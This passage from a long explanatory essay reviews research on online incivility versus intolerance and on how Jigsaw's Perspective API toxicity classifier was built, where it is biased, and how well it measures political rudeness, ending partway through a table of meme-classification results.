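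They are also compatible with the field experiments. A reader who dislikes a quarrel can scroll past it, but a councillor who receives a threat has to consider whether the sender knows where she lives. The debate may look as lively as ever to everyone else. *Women politicians face 'double burden' of online toxicity* (King's College London, 2025) argues that women may face more hostility than men and must also cope with what the attacks imply about their place in politics.

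This is a strong argument for acting against abuse, but only a partial one for toxicity filters. The politicians mostly describe threats, sexual humiliation and attacks on women for being women, which are closer to intolerance than to bad manners. A filter might catch a rape threat in a comment, but it could miss a post that gives a councillor's home address without using any rude words, and a text classifier cannot judge a deepfake. Nothing in these accounts justifies removing a comment that calls a housing policy "complete bullshit". Filters can also silence the people they are supposed to protect by mistakenly flagging their posts.

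### Rudeness in productive arguments

If incivility spoiled political discussion, one would expect to find it mostly where people had stopped reasoning with each other. Rossini found nearly the opposite in her Brazilian comments. Besides tone and intolerance, her coders recorded whether a comment disagreed with others in the thread and whether its author gave reasons. Incivility was about 1.3 times as likely where there was disagreement, and people were about 61% more likely to be uncivil when they justified an opinion. They were less likely to be uncivil when replying directly to somebody, which may mean that they aimed much of their rudeness at politicians and other people outside the conversation. (The coders accepted any attempt at a reason, good or bad.)

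Intolerance, by contrast, was most likely in discussions of stories about minorities and civil society, where Rossini argues it can do democracy the most harm. She also expected it to be more common where nobody disagreed, since people may voice extreme views more freely among those who share them. She states in the abstract of her article that it was, but the relationship between intolerance and disagreement was not significant in her statistical model, so that part of her account remains a conjecture.

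She also compared comments on Facebook with comments on the same stories on news sites, where moderators enforced strict rules. After she controlled for other factors, incivility was about equally common in both places, but intolerance was about 43% more likely on Facebook. The moderators seem to have removed a good deal of the intolerance but left most of the incivility, which suggests that human moderators can tell the two apart.

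Rossini's data cannot show whether the rudeness did any harm, because the coders saw only the comments people wrote, not the readers who looked at a thread and decided to stay out. Other research she reviews suggests that incivility puts off people who avoid conflict and mobilizes those who enjoy a heated debate. It can also draw attention to arguments, help people remember them and increase their interest in politics.

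The same comment can cause both anger and discouragement. In *Does online incivility cancel out the spiral of silence?*, Masullo, Lu and Fadnis (2021) exposed 1,126 participants to incivility in an online experiment to test whether feeling angry and feeling depressed had different effects on their willingness to speak out. Participants' intentions varied with the intensity of their emotional reaction. A rude forum may therefore become more active while losing its quieter members, and a count of comments would show only the increase in activity.

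Some communication researchers who used to look for ways to reduce incivility now argue against trying to eliminate it, for two main reasons. First, people disagree about what is uncivil, so a universal rule imposes one group's standard on everyone else, and that group is usually the one with more power. Second, rudeness can be useful to people with little power, as when women in mostly male workplaces swear to establish their authority. These researchers accept that a site may ban certain words to suit its audience, but they reject the goal of a sanitized space. They would rather see platforms act against harassment, such as campaigns that rally a crowd against one person.

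This argument against eliminating incivility is convincing, but it does not rule out reducing incivility in some places. The contagion experiments give a site good reason not to put its most insulting comments at the top of the page, though it can still publish them. The objection about power is also weaker when the rude speaker is the more powerful one, for instance when a minister's supporters insult a critic.

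### What users want platforms to remove

Platforms rely on users to report posts, so users' views of what is unacceptable matter in practice. In *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media*, Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues (2024) ran two sets of preregistered experiments, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting data. They showed each American participant one post and asked what a platform should do about it: nothing, add a warning label, show it to fewer people, delete it or suspend the account. Some posts criticized a target without toxic language. Others were uncivil or intolerant, or threatened to punch somebody in the face.

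In the first study, with 5,130 participants, the targets were LGBTQ people, billionaires, or truck drivers with Christian bumper stickers. Incivility raised the share of people who wanted any action by 19.3 percentage points compared with the non-toxic criticism, intolerance by 19.2, and threats by 41.9. In the second study, 3,734 people saw attacks on Democrats or Republicans. Incivility and intolerance each raised the share by 21 to 22 points, and threats by 52.

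Participants could tell the categories apart and usually picked the right label for the post they had seen. On average they still treated incivility and intolerance alike, but this varied greatly by target. Intolerance prompted more demand for action than incivility when the target was LGBTQ people, less when it was billionaires, and about the same when it was Christian truck drivers. Across all kinds of attack, 58.2% of participants wanted some action when the target was LGBTQ people, 36% when it was the truck drivers, and 21.4% when it was billionaires.

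Only about 11% of respondents would have deleted uncivil or intolerant posts about LGBTQ people, and about half wanted platforms to leave up posts saying that gay people should stay off television or go elsewhere. Even for threats against LGBTQ people, only about half favoured deletion or suspension. Democrats wanted more moderation than Republicans did, including when the target was a Republican. Since the sample contained too many Democrats, the public probably wants even less moderation than the respondents did.

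Most participants were judging an attack on somebody else, and such posts mainly harm their targets, so the participants' responses don't necessarily justify leaving nearly everything up. Equal standing is supposed to protect people from being outvoted on whether they count as citizens. An intolerant post's popularity is therefore not a good reason to leave it up, though there may be others.

The same reasoning limits what a majority may remove. Many readers might want an angry protest or an unpopular opinion removed, but that would not make the protest or the opinion intolerant.

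It is also unclear why people choose to do nothing. Pradel and colleagues suggest that some may believe bad speech has to stay visible so that others can answer it, while members of groups that often receive abuse may have grown so used to it that they no longer bother to report it. A platform might respect the first reason as a principle, but the second is closer to a symptom of the problem. Pradel and colleagues worry that removing only the most extreme posts, as most users seem to prefer, would leave marginalized people unable to take part freely.

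Some of the differences between targets may be reasonable, since few people will ever have the opportunity to punch a billionaire. But if users report posts the same way they answered these questions, a platform that acts mainly on reports will protect the groups its users sympathize with and neglect the others.

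## How does a toxicity classifier arrive at its score?

When a platform acts on user reports, its moderation reflects its users' sympathies. A toxicity classifier needs no reports, but it learns what to flag from people's ratings of earlier comments, so it depends just as much on the raters' judgement. Perspective API is the easiest classifier to examine because Jigsaw published an unusual amount about it. In *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Rieder and Skop (2021) used interviews, documentation and public code to work out how it was built.

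The project began after Jigsaw's researchers met women targeted by Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. The researchers concluded that abuse makes people give up on conversations, and that human moderators could not keep up with the number of comments. Jigsaw therefore set out to build software that imitates moderators' judgement.

### From comments to labels

Jigsaw first needed comments, and many came from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss and often quarrel over articles. Jigsaw's *Research* lists a public set of about 160,000 such comments, which 5,000 crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) rated for toxicity. Another set contains about two million comments from Civil Comments, a platform that news sites used until it shut down in 2017. The New York Times also shared 16 million moderated comments, but Jigsaw used those for separate scores, such as the likelihood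 that the newspaper's moderators would reject a comment.

For the main toxicity score, crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. At least ten workers rated each comment, and every worker had first passed a test on examples with known answers. They also labeled whether the comment was profane, sexually explicit, threatening, insulting or an attack on someone's identity, and Jigsaw used these labels for its other scores.

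In its early Wikipedia work, Jigsaw then combined all the ratings of a comment into a single label, according to Rieder and Skop. A later release included individual ratings from almost 9,000 people, usually with three to ten ratings per comment. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, a developer might use these to train a model to predict a likelihood of 70% when seven out of ten people call a comment toxic.

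### Rude, or likely to drive people away?

Taken literally, the definition in Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive someone away. The crowd workers' instructions, however, covered comments that were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". As Hartmann and colleagues point out, a worker could apply the label if either condition held, so the model learned from labels that do not match the published definition.

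The condition about leaving reflects the harm that Jigsaw wanted to prevent, but raters can only guess whether a comment would make a stranger leave. They can see whether it is rude, which may be why the instructions accepted rudeness alone. The word "otherwise" also suggests that whoever wrote the instructions assumed rude comments drive people away. The field experiment in which people spent less time on Facebook once toxic posts disappeared gives some reason to doubt that.

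Unlike the published definition, the instructions allowed a worker to label the first section's policy sentence, which calls a housing policy "complete bullshit", as toxic for its language alone, even if she was sure that no tenant would leave the discussion over it. The instructions also gave her a reason to label the vote sentence as toxic, since its courteous suggestion that Muslims should stop voting might well drive Muslims out of the discussion. But she would have had to imagine how a Muslim reader would react, which is harder than spotting a swear word.

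*Redefining Toxicity* (2025) makes the broader complaint that people disagree too much about what is rude for the definition to classify even "I don't like you". This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer, but less serious for a tool that estimates what share of readers would object, because readers don't have to agree for that estimate to work.

### From labels to a score

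Jigsaw then trained models on the labeled comments. The earliest based their scores only on which words a comment contained. Later ones represented each word as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways, and fed these lists into a neural network. Jigsaw has since moved to a multilingual model called Charformer. Training adjusts each model's internal settings until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model associates "idiot" with toxicity because raters labeled many comments containing the word as toxic, not because anyone wrote a rule that it is an insult. In the same way, it can pick up anything else that tends to accompany toxic labels.

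According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw then normalizes the scores against a set of comments, half of which are toxic. Few real forums have that proportion, which matters if one reads the score as a probability. Suppose a score of 0.8 correctly gives the probability that a comment from this set is toxic, which means odds of four to one. On a site where only one comment in ten is toxic, the odds before reading the comment are one to nine instead of one to one. The same evidence then gives odds of four to nine, or a probability of about 0.31.

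Hartmann and colleagues reject Jigsaw's claim that a score of 0.8 means eight in ten readers would find a comment toxic. They argue that the score reflects the model's confidence under an assumed even split between toxic and non-toxic comments, and does not measure how many raters agree or how common toxicity is.

A large survey from 2021 supports them. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked five Americans to rate each of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Of the comments that Perspective API scored at 0.9 or above, only about half were at least moderately toxic in the eyes of the median rater. (They counted "slightly toxic" as harmless, which makes the gap look larger.)

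In 82 of the 100 comments that Perspective API overrated most compared with the raters, the cause was profanity that the raters did not find toxic. "Holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, although every rater found it harmless. But the model could also miss profanity written without spaces. It scored "nofuckingbody" at 0.21 and the same words with spaces at 0.93. Among the comments it underrated most, the largest group (39%) were attacks on minorities, women and LGBTQ+ people.

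In the last step, the user chooses a threshold. The default in the Coral Project's plug-in is 0.8, while one of the field experiments on hiding toxic posts used 0.33. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often picked a threshold such as 0.7 for a particular study and did not always report it. A comment that scores 0.6 therefore counts as toxic in some studies but not in others.

Jigsaw advised users not to let the software moderate without human review, because it will always make some mistakes. It also advised them not to use scores to judge a person's character. Jigsaw and The New York Times developed a tool that groups comments by score, so that a moderator can approve many low-scoring ones at once. Coral's plug-in rejects comments automatically, which goes further than Jigsaw recommended.

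### Text without its surroundings

Perspective API scores text without information about who wrote it, whom it addresses or what came before. If somebody proposes taking the vote away from Muslims and somebody else replies "I completely agree", the reply is intolerant, but it gets the same score as it would under a harmless post. Conversely, the bus sentence can get a high score because it repeats a racist remark, even though it does so to condemn it.

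In Jigsaw's research, showing raters the surrounding conversation changed a significant share of their judgements, making some comments seem more toxic and others less. Giving classifiers that context did not make them more accurate, so people can evidently use information from a conversation that the classifiers of the time could not.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective API also scores only the first 501 characters of a comment, a limit that outside researchers reported in 2023 and that Jigsaw's documentation omits. This is about 80 or 90 words of English. Someone could write a polite opening paragraph and put the abuse in the next one, where it would not affect the score. A writer who quotes a long racist post and then rebuts it could be scored on the quotation alone. The limit makes little difference to short posts, but many political arguments are longer.

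### How "gay" became evidence of toxicity

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw investigated the best-known error of the early models, which gave unreasonably high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". They traced this to the training data, in which "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. People had used the word so often in insults that the models treated it as a sign of toxicity.

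An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that 10% of all training comments are toxic, but 60% of those containing "gay" are. The odds of toxicity, meaning the number of toxic comments for each harmless one, are 10 to 90 (0.11) for all comments and 60 to 40 (1.5) for comments containing "gay". The word therefore multiplies the odds by 13.5.

A simple model that treats each word as separate evidence multiplies the odds that a sentence is toxic by this factor, 13.5, whenever the sentence contains "gay". If a man writes that he teaches at the local school and the sentence scores 0.05, its odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. If he adds that he is gay, the odds become 0.053 × 13.5, or about 0.71. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability, which here is 0.71 ÷ 1.71, or about 0.42. A site with a threshold of 0.3 would reject the sentence, although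 he has said nothing against anyone.

These numbers are close to the real ones. In the researchers' test data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same was true of their training data, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, which gives a factor of 12.8. By the same arithmetic, the factor was roughly 2 for "Muslim" and 1.2 for "black".

Dixon and colleagues tested neural networks, which can take surrounding words into account instead of simply multiplying the evidence from each word. But a network learns to make a distinction only if ignoring it leads to errors in training. The training data contained few harmless comments about gay people, so treating the word "gay" as toxic caused few errors.

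The remedy is to add harmless examples. Suppose that the invented training set has a million comments, 1,000 of which contain "gay". Adding 5,000 harmless comments with the word barely changes the overall share of toxic comments, but it removes the effect:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments containing "gay" | 600 | 600 |
| Harmless comments containing "gay" | 400 | 5,400 |
| Share toxic | 60% | 10% |
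| Factor applied to the odds | 13.5 | 1 |
| Score of the teacher's sentence | 0.42 | 0.05 |

"I hate all gay people" should still score high in such a model, because "hate" remains evidence of toxicity.

Dixon and colleagues did much the same with real data. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to their 127,820 Wikipedia comments, choosing passages that contained the identity terms with the most skewed toxicity labels. They assumed that published articles were harmless, and raters who checked 1,000 of the passages agreed that 99.5% were harmless. They also matched the passages to the comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the models were sensitive to length.

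To test the result, the researchers inserted identity terms into harmless sentence templates, such as "I am [term]", and toxic ones, such as "I hate all [term]". This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, with only the identity term varying within each template. They also trained a control model with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia to check whether any additional text would have helped.

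The remedy reduced the differences in false positive rates between terms by 29%, while the random passages slightly increased them. The model remained just as good at telling toxic from harmless in ordinary comments. This is good evidence that the training data had caused part of the problem and that Jigsaw could reduce it with little loss of accuracy. However, most of the differences remained, and the method only helps with terms someone has thought to list. Template sentences are also much simpler than real arguments about sexuality or religion.

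*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), a follow-up from Jigsaw, mentions other possible causes besides uneven data: the makeup of a site's users, the prejudices of the people who label comments and the way developers select comments for labeling. Adding encyclopedia articles to the training data doesn't correct the labels of a rater who considers any mention of homosexuality offensive.

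### Whose judgement the labels record

Raters often disagree. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, 17,280 people rated 20 comments each, and all five raters of a comment gave the same answer on only 15% of the comments. The researchers deliberately included many borderline comments, so people would agree more often about ordinary ones, but sites most need guidance on the borderline ones.

Personal experience explained some of the disagreement. Other things being equal, the odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for those who had not. The odds were only 0.78 times as high for people who had seen others attacked, perhaps because they had grown used to toxic content. The odds were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ people as for others, and 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who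 considered it unimportant. Men and women did not clearly differ, and neither did liberals and conservatives.

Politics can still matter, despite the last result. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found that it mattered in a different way for each of three kinds of post. They asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts: five that were prejudiced against Black people, five that contained swearing and five in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans.

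Conservatives tended to find the prejudiced posts less offensive than liberals did (a correlation of −0.37, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one) and the swearing more offensive (0.17). Such tendencies could cancel out in a mixed collection of comments, which may be why Kumar and colleagues found no overall difference.

Beliefs about race mattered more. People who scored higher on a standard questionnaire about racist beliefs found the prejudiced posts less offensive (−0.51), while people who thought hate speech was harmful found them more offensive (0.45).

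Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective API's scores with ratings from a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts. For the prejudiced posts, the scores correlated somewhat more strongly with ratings from people with more racist beliefs (0.29) than with ratings from people with fewer (0.17). This hints that the model's scores reflected one group's view. But both correlations are weak, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers describe the comparison as a pilot.

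Combining ratings into one label hides these patterns. Suppose five people rate a comment from 0 (not at all toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). If three say 0 and two say 4, the average is 1.6. If two say 1 and three say 2, the average is also 1.6. The first comment may be a vicious attack that only its targets recognize, and the second may be mildly annoying to everyone, but a model trained on averages learns to give both the same score.

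Minorities are at a particular disadvantage. If one rater in ten belongs to a group, and everyone in that group finds a comment toxic while nobody else does, only 10% of raters will call it toxic. Recruiting raters in proportion to the population would not change this. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a study by Jigsaw researchers, found that raters' identities significantly affected how they judged comments about identity.

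Averaging does reduce the influence of careless raters, and a site that applies the same rules to everyone needs a single decision on each comment. But discarding the individual ratings makes it impossible to distinguish carelessness from genuine disagreement. Pachinger, Planitzer and colleagues (2025) had people rate 1,983 posts from one of Jigsaw's datasets again and kept every answer. They found that five ratings per post were enough to show meaningful patterns of disagreement and helped separate these from errors.

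Much of the disagreement is between individuals rather than groups. Kumar and colleagues used Perspective API's scores to predict which comments people personally wanted to see. The predictions were right 37% of the time with one threshold for everyone, at best 44% with a threshold for each demographic group, and 68% with a threshold for each person. The 68% figure is probably too high, because the researchers fitted each person's threshold to just 20 ratings and seem to have tested it on the same ones, but demographic traits such as age or religion still predicted people's preferences poorly.

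### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, which was sensible because slang changes and the early versions had known faults. But users could not keep using an old version, and Jigsaw said it could not announce every update. A researcher who submitted the same comment twice might get two different scores without learning why.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the consequences in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages. Researchers ask language models to complete these openings, called prompts, to see whether the models produce toxic text. The collection's creators had scored the prompts with Perspective API by September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues scored them again with it in February 2023.

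About 10,000 prompts that had scored above 0.5 now scored below it, and only 232 moved the other way. The researchers report a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts, but the counts in their table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give a fall of 46%.

Many of the changes were improvements. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for a question about developing an internet-connected product fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Words such as "black" and "white" were common in the prompts that the new version no longer labelled toxic, which suggests that Jigsaw had reduced the classifier's identity-term bias. The prompts whose scores rose most contained unusual or compound swear words that the old version had missed.

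But when a classifier is improved, its new scores can't be compared with its old ones. A researcher who compares a competitor's published score from 2020 with her own system's score from 2023 may report progress that comes entirely from the classifier's update. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored old outputs from language models in a widely used ranking, some of the models changed places. The researchers recommend always rescoring earlier texts along with new ones and recording the date.

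### The closure and the archive

Users can follow that advice with Perspective API only until 31 December 2026, when Jigsaw closes the service. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. It stopped accepting new users in February 2026 and offers no help with moving to another service.

Researchers who lose Perspective API also lose a common basis for comparing results. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the tool. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for judging other classifiers, 50 to measure online discussion, 29 to filter training text for language models, and 61 to test language models. The other 18 critiqued it. The tool became so common partly because it was free, fast and backed by Google, and partly because earlier studies had used it, so newcomers who wanted comparable results had to use it too.

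Critics argue that Perspective API was never fit for such a central role. Their objections include a definition of toxicity that doesn't match the raters' instructions, missing context, scores whose meaning is unclear and unannounced updates. Jigsaw also did not document who the raters were. Without that information, outsiders can show that the model treats some groups' language differently, but not whether the cause was the choice of raters, their instructions or the comments they saw.

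Some of this criticism exists because Jigsaw published data, described its methods and disclosed its own model's bias. The critics concede that competing products may be no better, since outsiders know much less about them. In tests on real-world hate speech, Perspective API did poorly but still outperformed models from universities. The case against relying on it for research is still strong, because scores used as a scientific measure need a stable and documented meaning, even if they come from the best tool available.

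To preserve part of the record, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective API's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 public datasets. The archive includes an identifier for each snippet but not its text, which users have to get from the original dataset. Some of the texts may no longer be available. Researchers can still compare a new classifier with Perspective API on the rest, but only using the scores recorded when the archive was made.

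## Do toxicity scores track disrespect in political speech?

Political scientists have used toxicity scores to measure how rude politicians are. *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) applied Perspective API to all 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress had posted since 2009, and found that incivility rose by 23% over a decade. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) used Detoxify, the open-source classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, and counted a legislator's post as uncivil if it scored above 0.82. Only 0.8% of the Twitter posts were uncivil by this measure, but about 47% of Democratic legislators and 33% of Republican ones had written at least one such post.

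Such findings depend on construct validity, which is how well an instrument measures the concept it is supposed to measure. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* treats it as reasonable to assume that toxicity scores measure incivility, since Jigsaw's definition of toxicity mentions rudeness and political scientists often define incivility as rudeness. Other researchers have tested this assumption by comparing the scores with people's judgements of political texts.

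### Precision, recall and F1

Many of these tests report a figure called F1, which combines two simpler ones. At a threshold of 0.8, the software of the invented news site from the first section flagged 60 comments, including 50 of the 100 toxic ones. Precision is the share of flagged texts that belong to the category, here 50 out of 60, or 0.83. Recall is the share of the category that the software flags, here 50 out of 100, or 0.50. The formula for F1 is

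F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

which gives 0.63. At the lower threshold of 0.5, the software flagged 120 comments, 80 of them toxic. Its precision fell to 0.67 and its recall rose to 0.80, so F1 rose to 0.73.

A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1. F1 is low if either precision or recall is very low. For example, a classifier that never flags a harmless comment but finds only a tenth of the toxic ones has an F1 of 0.18. Unlike accuracy, F1 doesn't count harmless texts correctly left unflagged, so a classifier can't score well on a rare category by flagging nothing.

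### Three news programmes

*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) tested Perspective API on transcripts of three American television programmes: PBS NewsHour, a fairly restrained public news broadcast, The Rachel Maddow Show on the left-leaning MSNBC, and Hannity on the right-leaning Fox News. It used the 17 days in February 2019 for which transcripts of all three were available.

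A student read each transcript and marked the turns (stretches of speech by one person) that seemed notably uncivil or civil. The team then selected 219 passages of about 200 words, or roughly a minute of talk each. Of these, 105 contained an uncivil turn, 66 contained a civil one, and 48 were random. Two other students rated each passage without knowing why the team had selected it. They used four ten-point scales: polite to rude, friendly to hostile, cooperative to quarrelsome, and calm to agitated. Averaging these ratings gave each passage a score from 1 (most civil) to 10 (most uncivil). The raters largely agreed, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.86 for the different pairs of raters.

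| Programme | Human rating of passages (1–10) | Perspective API score of passages (0–1) | Uncivil turns per show, human reader | Turns per show scoring 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hannity | 7.09 | 0.33 | 4.53 | 6.18 |
| Maddow | 4.97 | 0.15 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| PBS NewsHour | 3.87 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 1.41 |

Hannity was the least civil programme by both human ratings and Perspective API scores, but the two measures ranked Maddow and PBS in opposite order. Human readers found about four times as many uncivil turns on Maddow as on PBS, while Perspective API flagged nearly five times as many on PBS as on Maddow. The correlation between human ratings and Perspective scores was 0.51 for passages and 0.29 for whole transcripts.

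One reason is that Perspective API missed sarcasm. In one passage, Maddow mocked President Trump for proposing Fourth of July fireworks as though he had invented the custom. The raters gave it 7.63, but Perspective API gave it 0.10. Hannity's insults were more direct. A passage in which he called journalists "psychos" who were "too stupid to listen" got 8.13 from the raters and 0.80 from the API.

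The scores were also too noisy to distinguish civil speech from borderline speech. They rose with the human ratings only above a rating of about 6. Below that, passages with higher scores were not reliably less civil. This hardly matters when looking for the worst remarks, since only one of the civil or borderline passages scored above 0.5. But the average score for a whole programme mostly reflects noise.

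To find out where the noise came from, Hede and colleagues put 2,671 words from the programmes into five neutral sentences, such as "We wrote WORD on the page." They had judged 65 of the words offensive. About half of these did not raise any sentence's toxicity score to 0.5, so Perspective API's scores did not depend only on whether a sentence contained an offensive word. The other half raised at least one sentence to 0.5, even though the sentences only mentioned the word.

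About 50 inoffensive words also pushed at least one sentence to a score of 0.5 or above. They included "gay", "Muslim" and "women", despite Jigsaw's earlier attempt to correct such errors. Others were "hypocrisy", "Dick", which was always a name in these programmes, and words that are hard to avoid when reporting violent crime, such as "killed", "shooting" and "rape".

A further 325 words raised scores less dramatically, among them "Republicans", "Democrats", "voters", "police" and "you". Words needed an average score only just above 0.11 to qualify, so the list also includes "eggs" and "oxygen". We can learn little from any single word on this longer list, but PBS had more than twice as many segments with such words as Maddow did. Together with the missed sarcasm, this helps explain why the software ranked the two programmes in the wrong order.

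The students' ratings are an imperfect standard. All the raters were undergraduates at one American university, and Vargiu and colleagues argue that perceptions of incivility vary with the setting. The four scales measure tone, so a guest who is agitated about an injustice gets a less civil rating than a calm one, even if she respects everyone in the studio. But rudeness is what Perspective API should be good at detecting, so its errors on these scales are more damaging than errors on a measure of whether speakers treat each other as equals would be. Jigsaw has since updated the model, and some of the trigger words may no longer affect its scores.

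### Tweets from Congress

Television transcripts are unlike the short online comments that Jigsaw trained its model on. Tweets are more similar, but the results for politicians' tweets were no better. In *Incivility or Invalidity?*, the political scientists Bryan Gervais, Connor Dye and Amber Chin (2025) compared Perspective API's scores for congressional tweets with human coding of political incivility. Hartmann and colleagues report that the highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33.

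If precision and recall were equal at that threshold, two-thirds of the tweets the classifier flagged would have been civil, and it would have missed two-thirds of the uncivil ones. If it had instead caught every uncivil tweet, about four in five of the tweets it flagged would have been civil. Gervais and his colleagues tried all thresholds, so a poor choice of threshold can't explain the result.

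The figure also implies that no more than about 20% of the tweets were uncivil. A threshold of 0 flags every tweet, so recall is 1 and precision equals the share of uncivil tweets. If that share were higher than about 20%, F1 at that threshold would exceed 0.33. A high F1 is harder to achieve for a rare category, which explains part of the poor result, but anyone who studies Congress this way will face the same difficulty.

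This does not necessarily undermine the finding that politicians have become ruder. If a classifier misses half of the uncivil tweets every year, its count will still double when the true number doubles. But its errors may change with the news. If members of Congress start writing more about shootings and sexual assault, their average toxicity score could rise even if they are no ruder than before.

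*Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) also finds an upward trend, but it uses the language model GPT-4.1 to rate politicians' tweets from 0 (civil) to 3 under written instructions. A tweet that criticizes a policy or a party without insults, contempt or profanity counts as civil. Frimer and colleagues may therefore be right about the trend, but toxicity scores alone are weak evidence for it. The GPT-4.1 ratings are limited too, because they mix tone with disrespect. The same scale covers profanity used only for emphasis, which counts as mildly uncivil, and attacks on an opponent's legitimacy.

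### Datasets with separate labels

To see which kind of disrespect a classifier detects, researchers need texts with separate labels for tone and intolerance. *It's Not Just Hate* (Bianchi, Hills and colleagues, 2022) presents such a dataset, made up of 40,136 British and American tweets about immigration. Ten trained students labeled the tweets and discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

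Four labels covered incivility: profanity, insults, outrage and character assassination. Two covered intolerance: discrimination and hostility (including dehumanizing language, serious threats and threats to democracy). Discrimination was the most common label, applied to 10,437 tweets, compared with 4,074 for profanity. A tweet could have several labels, and just over half had none.

These counts do not show how common each kind is on Twitter. Intolerance is fairly rare, so Bianchi and colleagues used Perspective API to oversample tweets likely to be toxic for about 60% of the dataset. This saves labor but probably leaves out some of the politest intolerance, which tends to get low toxicity scores. A model may therefore look better at detecting intolerance on this dataset than it would on ordinary tweets.

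The best model trained on these tweets reached a macro-F1 of 0.77, which is the unweighted average of its F1 scores for the six labels and for "incivility" and "intolerance" as a whole. Software can therefore learn these distinctions fairly well from examples that people have labeled.

Existing classifiers did not make the same distinctions. *Reviewing the Performance of Automated Incivility Classifiers* (Bruns, 2024) summarizes a conference talk in which Rossini, who worked on the dataset, compared the classifiers with the human labels. Tweets with profanity and insults got the highest toxicity scores, while discrimination, hostility and character assassination scored low. The categories she considers most dangerous to democracy ranked near the bottom.

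Pendzel and colleagues provide exact figures for Perspective API on MUPID, their dataset of political tweets that crowd workers labeled for impoliteness and intolerance. They counted a tweet as flagged if its toxicity score was at least 0.5, and compared the results with those of other models. These included DeBERTa, a language model they trained further on their own labeled tweets, and GPT-4, a general-purpose model now several generations old, which they gave a definition of each category and three examples.

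| Model | Impoliteness: precision | Recall | F1 | Intolerance: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| DeBERTa | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

Most of the tweets that Perspective API flagged were impolite, but it missed more than half of the impolite tweets. It was barely useful for detecting intolerance. Its precision was 0.20, and flagging tweets at random would have achieved nearly 0.18, because about 18% of the tweets in the dataset were intolerant.

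A lower threshold would have fixed much of the problem with impoliteness. Pendzel and colleagues also report a measure that does not depend on the threshold: the chance that a randomly chosen impolite tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen tweet that is not impolite. Guesswork gives 0.5. Perspective API reached 0.84, almost as good as DeBERTa's 0.86. For intolerance it reached only 0.67, compared with DeBERTa's 0.85, which means that no choice of threshold would make it a good detector. (The researchers had used other Perspective API scores to select some of the tweets, which may have flattered it slightly.)

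However, some of the human labels for intolerance are questionable. Crowd workers applied the label to a tweet telling Republicans that they "don't even know how to keep the electricity on", and to another accusing "lefties" of lying about the economy. Neither tweet denies anyone's rights, so a model could reasonably classify both as tolerant. Because MUPID counts hostility to a whole party as intolerance, the low figures partly reflect a broad category. That cannot explain the whole gap, since DeBERTa was much better at predicting the same labels.

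### Memes

Memes, or pictures with captions, are a useful comparison because intolerance takes a different form in them. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) relabeled 2,030 memes from a widely used benchmark that had labeled them only "hateful" or "neutral". Half were civil and tolerant, 31% were uncivil and intolerant, 13% were uncivil but tolerant, and 6% were civil but intolerant.

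They tested models that process images and text together. They report F1 as a weighted average over a category and its opposite (intolerant and tolerant memes, for example). This average tends to be higher than F1 for the rarer category alone, so the figures are not comparable with those for MUPID.

| Model | Incivility | Intolerance | Hatefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no further training | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
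| LLaVA-1.6, trained on all three labels | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, trained on all three labels | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

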